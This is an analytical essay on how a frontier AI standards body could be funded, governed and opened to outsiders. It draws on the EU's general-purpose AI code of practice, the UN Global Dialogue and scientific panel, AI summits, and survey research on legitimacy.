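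A private body's first directors are harder to appoint, because no independent directors exist yet to approve them. For a body created by law, Thomas proposes that the statute name the first directors or set up a selection committee that includes civil society. The three laboratories behind the Standards Authority have no such committee. According to 李, their working group has itself been discussing candidates for chief executive and chair.

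A governance body also depends on its funders. Thomas estimates that a skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million, more than thirty times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. Only governments and the industry can readily pay that much, and a developer that covers a third of the budget has influence even without a vote.

Thomas would weaken this influence by charging companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Some of the largest suppliers are also frontier developers or own stakes in them, so this works only if the law obliges them to pay. Gondwe also wants the law to require the funding, with an independent administrator to handle it.

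Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what counts as safe. This is probably the most practical idea for a voluntary body, because writing standards costs much less than testing models, and foundations or governments could plausibly fund the standards work. Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit funding and access to their models together for several years, so that no company can quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

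### Deadlock, unelected representatives and captured members

All these protections make it easier to block a decision. In the five-member example, raising the requirement from 6 votes to 8 gives the small developers 29% of the power but cuts the number of combinations of members that can pass a decision from 16 to 7. Deadlock favours those who want no rule where none exists yet, and it keeps everyone bound by existing rules that have become outdated.

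Thomas's remedy is to let the supervising agency ask the self-regulatory body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response is late or inadequate. Companies would then have a reason to compromise. A voluntary body has no such supervisor, but its members could agree in advance to let the independent directors adopt a temporary rule.

A seat for the public raises the question of who fills it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out that there is no agreed definition of the public interest, which makes the choice of decision-makers more important. Twenty-eight politically diverse organisations asked the White House to publish its testing framework. The public elected none of them, and they would probably disagree about most safety rules.

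Founders could let a broad register of organisations elect the public directors, much as small brokers elect theirs. This would show that the directors had support among organised groups, but large campaign organisations might dominate, and people who belong to no organisation would have no vote. Alternatively, a randomly selected panel of citizens could interview candidates and choose two or three directors. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* describes experiments with citizens' assemblies on AI, such as one in Snohomish, though these give advice rather than choose directors. The panel's members would know less about AI than the companies do, but choosing a trustworthy director requires less technical knowledge than writing a test.

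Representation of other countries is equally disputed. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments as well as public-interest organisations, because an American certificate will carry little weight abroad if foreigners had no part in it. Thomas would deny foreign companies votes and board seats even though they would have to obey the rules, and compares them with foreign companies listed on American exchanges. The two positions are compatible, since an allied government could have a seat while its companies did not, but this arrangement is unlikely to satisfy Mistral or Cohere.

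Small members may also vote as a large one wishes. An AI start-up often rents its computing power from a larger company, and may have taken its investment too. Suppose that in the five-member body, with 7 votes needed, one small developer always votes with the large developer that supplies its computers. Together they now act as a member with 4 votes:

| Member | Power when all vote independently | Power when one small developer follows a large one |
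|---|---|---|
| Large developer with a follower | 26% | 42% |
| Each other large developer | 26% | 25% |
| Small developer that follows | 11% | None of its own |
| Other small developer | 11% | 8% |

The seat that the founders created to protect small companies has made one large company much stronger and weakened the other small company. A body could count companies with close financial ties as one member and require everyone to disclose such ties. Secret ballots would also help by preventing a supplier from checking how its customer voted, although they would keep outsiders from checking too.

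Small members can also give up power openly. Before 2007, small brokers had the same vote as large ones in elections for the board of FINRA's predecessor. The merger that created FINRA replaced this with voting classes based on firm size. Members approved the change, and each firm received $35,000.

### Analysis: dividing decisions in a frontier AI standards body

The following division applies these designs to AI by reserving the secret work for a small group and sharing decisions about public rules widely. It is an analysis, and no existing body works this way.

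| Decision | Who could make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to test for and what safeguards to require | All members, voting in chambers | The rules affect everyone and will be public |
| Which models the rules cover | Independent directors | Developers gain by drawing the line around their rivals |
| Exact test questions | Security-cleared technical staff | Developers could train on published questions |
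| Whether a particular model passes | Staff without ties to developers, with an appeal to independent directors | Competitors should not judge one another |
| Urgent warnings about attacks | A small cleared group, which reports to the board afterwards | A vote would take too long |
| Budget and senior appointments | The full board | These decisions shape all the others |

Three chambers would suit the first of these decisions: frontier developers, other AI developers and users, and public-interest organisations. Companies that publish open-weight models below the frontier would have a vote in the second chamber, which they would not have under Thomas's design. He would make companies that deploy open-weight models follow the supervisor's rules but give them no part in the self-regulatory body.

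Requiring all three chambers to agree would protect each of them, but it would also let any one of them block an urgent rule. The members could therefore make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Two chambers could adopt a stricter rule for six months, but all three would have to agree to make it permanent or to relax an existing rule. This would also make it harder for members admitted in stages to obstruct new rules.

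The frontier developers would risk having the other two chambers impose a rule that mainly burdens them. The six-month limit reduces that risk, provided the same two chambers cannot simply renew the rule. People would also argue about what counts as stricter. A new test might catch more cyberattacks but fewer biological dangers, so someone independent would have to decide before the vote whether it is stricter.

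The group with security clearances should be small, but it should include several independent directors as well as employees of the largest laboratories, so that someone outside the companies can examine the evidence. Thomas notes that foreigners cannot obtain the American clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests. That is a reason to exclude them from those tests, but not from debates about public rules.

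Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the laboratory sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the body to define these levels from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when the limits are vague. The body could also review each secret finding once a year and publish it unless the cleared directors still saw a danger.

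Some inequality would remain. If the cleared group reported that a secret test had shown that a safeguard was too weak, most members would have to vote on a replacement without seeing the result. The cleared directors could confirm that the evidence supported the report, but the others would have to trust them.

This arrangement would let a company like Cohere help write the rules without seeing the answers to the tests. It would help Meta much less, since Meta could vote against a 30-day review and still lose.

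## Consultation and observer status for non-members

Even with chambers and reserved seats, most of the organisations and states that a frontier AI body affects will have no vote in it. Founders can still let them read drafts, comment, watch meetings or get help preparing a case. Founders find this easier to offer than a seat because members keep the final decision. For the same reason, outsiders often doubt that these offers are worth much.

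### What outsiders can get without a vote

| Form of participation | What it gives an outsider | When it can change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Published drafts | Time to find mistakes and organise | Before the members have settled the text |
| Comment period | A way to submit evidence | If the drafters take the comments seriously, which outsiders cannot check |
| Comment period with written reasons for rejection | An answer to each important objection | If somebody else can send a badly reasoned decision back |
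| Observer seat | Early information, contact with members and sometimes a right to speak | If a voting member takes up the observer's proposal |
| Funded travel | Presence at the meeting | Only together with a right to speak or vote |
| Technical help | Staff or training to assess a draft | Mainly when the recipient already has a vote it cannot use well |

Publishing drafts is the least a body can do. The 28 organisations that wrote to the White House about its secret testing framework asked for little more than that.

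Comments have the best chance of changing a decision when someone other than the drafters can check the responses to them. In the United States, federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, take comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can overturn a rule if they do not. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan for 23 states because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to respond properly to one objection. Commenters, who had no vote at the agency, had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. Courts do not review a private AI body's reasons in this way, but the body could let its independent directors send a rule back when the reasons for rejecting a comment are missing or weak.

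An observer hears about plans early but can seek changes only by persuading a member to propose them, and members can always discuss sensitive points without observers present. Early information is still useful to a small laboratory that would otherwise learn about a new test on the day it took effect.

Travel money and technical help matter most to governments that have a vote or a right to speak but cannot use it. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points out that some governments have nobody who can follow a technical negotiation, or no budget to send anyone. He recommends paying for expertise and opening the procedures at the same time, because neither works alone. In the climate talks, for example, lawyers from a London non-profit advised a group of small island states from about 1990, and in 1994 the group submitted the first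 draft of a protocol to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was much weaker than that draft, but without the lawyers the islands might not have submitted one.

Consultation can also help an opponent. In the earlier numerical example, an outsider facing a loss of 10 tried to block the rules, because trying was worthwhile whenever the loss exceeded 7.5. Suppose its comments persuade the members to soften the rules until its loss is only 7. It would accept the softened rules if its chance of blocking them were still 0.4. But if reading the drafts early also helps it organise and raises that chance to 0.5, the threshold falls to 6 and it still tries to block them.

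### The EU's code of practice

Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops (Euronews, 2025). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act gives model providers the leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting one.

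The providers had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, reports that the other 350 or so organisations could do much less. They submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during meetings. According to the investigation's sources, officials never circulated the minutes of the provider workshops, despite promising to. Civil society did not get its own workshop until after the third draft, when officials said that only minor changes were still possible.

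Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers in the process. Those stakeholders did heavily outnumber the developers, but the developers had better access.

The clearest sign that this access mattered is a change in how the code treated discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for it to become optional, and in the third draft it did. The final code requires developers to assess four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), and discrimination is not one of them. Still, the Commission was already trying to reduce regulation and the US government was pressing it to go further, so the drafters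 might have made the same change without either company's request.

Civil society groups objected to the third draft too. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) protested that the draft had reduced protections against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix.

In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model developers. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. But insiders said that the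 consultants collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments has considerable influence over which arguments reach the drafters.

The timing of access also mattered. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting ended. Once drafting was over, no one could change individual provisions. When a Member of the European Parliament complained that the finished code seemed to excuse some developers from recording energy use, the Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman.

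### Who signed the code, and why Meta did not

Euronews reported that on 1 August 2025 the European Commission named 26 companies among the first signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As of September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Mistral, Cohere, IBM and every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta.

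Meta was among the companies invited to the provider workshops. It called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. The third draft gave developers much of what they wanted, especially on copyright, but Meta still refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Google had similar access and made similar objections, but it signed. Consulting a company, and even making concessions to it, therefore does not guarantee that it will accept the result.

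Meta also lost fairly little by refusing to sign the code. It still has to obey the AI Act, but it can show compliance by other means, with more paperwork and less legal certainty. It also gave up a place in the taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that signatories have set up to discuss how to apply the code.

Companies probably gained less influence from the right to comment than from their ability to withhold a signature. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be a joke if the big developers did not sign, so the drafters wanted to give them just enough to get them to sign. Reporters Without Borders, which was worried about deepfakes and propaganda, walked out of the process, but leaving gave it no comparable leverage because the code could go ahead without it.

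### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is much more open but has so far decided much less. *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the General Assembly resolution that created it, provides for one meeting a year of up to two days. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Nobody votes on the summary, so even governments were in effect being consulted at the first session.

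The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, spent six months gathering views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. When they asked for volunteers to help lead the thematic discussions, they got 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2026). In April, 32 civil society organisations had sent them a list of requests, according to Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The organisations asked for at least half the speaking time for non-governmental participants, a civil society liaison, help with travel costs, and reports explaining what the organisers had done with each contribution.

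The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the co-chairs' count of more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Non-governmental speakers appeared even in the segment for senior officials, where Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications gave a keynote, published by APC (2026).

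The 18-page summary came out on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
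- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These four points roughly indicate whose views counted. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. The first two points both involve capacity, and none of the four is mainly about the safety of advanced models, so the result looks closer to the governments' priorities. But the Assembly had told the Dialogue from the start to work on development and digital divides, so the co-chairs may have been following their instructions rather than ignoring the other submissions.

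Governments also disagreed. The EU and Australia based their statements on human rights law, while Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. Uruguay mentioned them in its national statement, but the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries for which Uruguay spoke in July, did not. A country that negotiates through a bloc has more influence but may have to drop a point its partners dislike.

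In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs for bringing in many kinds of participants, but said there were few opportunities to talk with governments directly and that too few women and Indigenous people were heard. They made three requests that would be easy to meet: help with visas, confirmation when someone is on the speakers' list, and a way to contribute without being given a turn to speak. They also wanted the summary to call for bans on uses such as social scoring and biometric mass surveillance, but no published version of the four points includes this.

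Participation will become less equal when the results start to matter more. Before the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the new co-chairs are to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The resolution reserves these negotiations for governments, although the co-chairs must take other contributions into account. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which participants noted that the Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after the one in May 2027.

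### The scientific panel and the ITU's commission

The same resolution gives people outside government a more definite role by creating a panel of 40 scientists and other experts. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks. More than 2,600 people applied through the Secretary-General's open call, and every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General then proposed the members, with no more than two from any country or institution. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

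It is hard to tell whether civil society influenced these rules. In April 2025, ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* criticised a draft for giving governments too large a role in choosing the panel and asked for strong safeguards against states and companies. The final text includes some safeguards. But governments were already arguing about their role in choosing the panel. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted more say over nominations and that richer countries firmly opposed this. The letter may have helped the richer countries' case, or they may have prevailed without it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel has still not shown how it secures its independence.

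The panel can influence decisions only through evidence, because the resolution forbids it from prescribing policy. In its preliminary report, published five days before the Dialogue, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no recommendations, to keep politics out of the evidence.

Civil society was far less satisfied with another new body that met in Geneva that week, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had just launched. Its members include heads of state and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, and its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than thirty organisations protested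 at the apparent lack of civil society and academic members. In the same letter, they thanked the Dialogue's co-chairs for their efforts to include such groups.

### Participation in the AI summits

Governments have also given outsiders more to do at successive AI summits. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, compare them:

| Summit | What civil society and academics could do | Main limit |
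|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | A few took part | Most stayed outside |
| Paris, 2025 | Join a steering committee and working groups | Uneven influence and restricted access to the main summit |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Join working groups and hold official sessions; the public could attend too | Little connection to the negotiations, and no entry on the day the prime minister spoke |

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which summit organisers invite more and more civil society speakers but still exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. They helped to run an event in New Delhi for over 400 people, so they know the process well but also have an interest in a larger role. They attribute the paradox to the lack of a permanent secretariat and a standard way of handling contributions, which means that each host starts again and outside groups often learn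 late what they can influence. This explanation is convincing in part because it doesn't depend on organisers acting in bad faith.

Companies with no formal role can still speak directly to decision-makers. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders discussed regulation over a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and others. The companies had no vote, but talking with seven heads of government is more useful to them than most public comment periods.

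### Survey experiments on public acceptance

Supporters of consultation often argue that people accept decisions more readily when outsiders have taken part. Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments, in which respondents read different descriptions of an institution and then judge it. Because the descriptions are assigned at random, researchers can attribute differences between the groups' average answers to what each group read.

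In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (2013), Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer varied what respondents read about the part civil society groups played in international climate policymaking. Respondents considered the process more legitimate when these groups were involved.

For *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg surveyed the general public in four countries in different parts of the world about organisations that deal with the economy, climate and health. Respondents read descriptions that varied in how an organisation made decisions and how well it performed. Both affected people's views of the organisation in all three fields, so open procedures can help an AI body's reputation but are unlikely to make up for tests that miss serious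 dangers.

These experiments measure citizens' opinions, not whether an excluded company, government or campaign group stops resisting. A respondent spends a few minutes on a short description and usually has nothing at stake, while Meta's staff had studied several drafts of the EU code and knew what it would require of them. Public opinion can still affect outsiders' chances. A more open process might have left campaigners against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement with fewer arguments, though it would have made no difference to a private phone call between Mark Zuckerberg and President Trump.

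### When consultation increases distrust

Psychologists have found that letting people speak without giving them influence over the outcome can make a procedure seem fairer, but can also leave people less satisfied. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave students a work target. Students who could comment on it considered the procedure fairer than those who could not, even when they spoke only after the decision was final. But in the 1970s, Robert Folger had found that people who had a say and still got a poor result were sometimes less satisfied than people who had no say. In a follow-up, he and his colleagues found this frustration when participants learned that somebody else also thought the result unfair.

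The second finding may fit AI governance better, because civil society groups constantly compare experiences and often write their complaints together. The open letter to the ITU objects to consultations in which groups have little influence over the outcome and comment after others have set the priorities. One participant in the EU process told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying involved let officials "rubber stamp" the code, but that leaving might have made it even weaker.

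Better consultation would not satisfy everyone. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which the forum wrote with the Global South Alliance just before the UN Dialogue, argues that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy because a few American and Chinese companies control it. It calls for public computing power and an end to the exploitation of workers and resources. Groups with these aims would probably keep campaigning even if the Dialogue answered every comment.

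A body can at least avoid raising false hopes. If its members have already decided that models need testing and want advice only on how long the tests should take, they should say so in the invitation.

### What to publish about comments

Outsiders cannot judge a consultation from the number of people who attended. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, propose checking whether affected groups' knowledge actually shaped the conclusions. To make that possible, a body could publish:

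- every draft, with the changes marked
- the main comments, grouped where they overlap, with the decision on each and the reason for it
- a log of private meetings with developers, and any wording they proposed
- the share of important requests accepted from each kind of participant
- the disagreements that remain.

When the third draft of the EU code appeared, a log like this would have let anyone see that Google and Microsoft had made the same request about discrimination. Campaigners instead had to obtain confidential papers to find this out.

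Acceptance rates can overstate how much influence non-members have. A body could accept eighty corrections of wording and reject the one request that mattered, so an independent reviewer should decide which requests count as important. Members may also have already planned a change before a comment asked for it. Influence is more likely if members dropped a position they had defended in an earlier draft and named the evidence that changed their minds.

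Answering comments takes work but is feasible. At half an hour each, the UN's 1,500 submissions would take 750 hours, or about four weeks for a team of five. Some answers would have to stay vague because a full explanation might reveal a secret test. The independent directors with security clearance could read the full answers and confirm that the public versions were fair.

Delay is a bigger problem, because sixty days for comments and another month for answers could use up much of the time before a dangerous capability spreads. The members could adopt an urgent rule temporarily and take comments while it was in force. They would have to answer the comments before making the rule permanent, while they could still change it.
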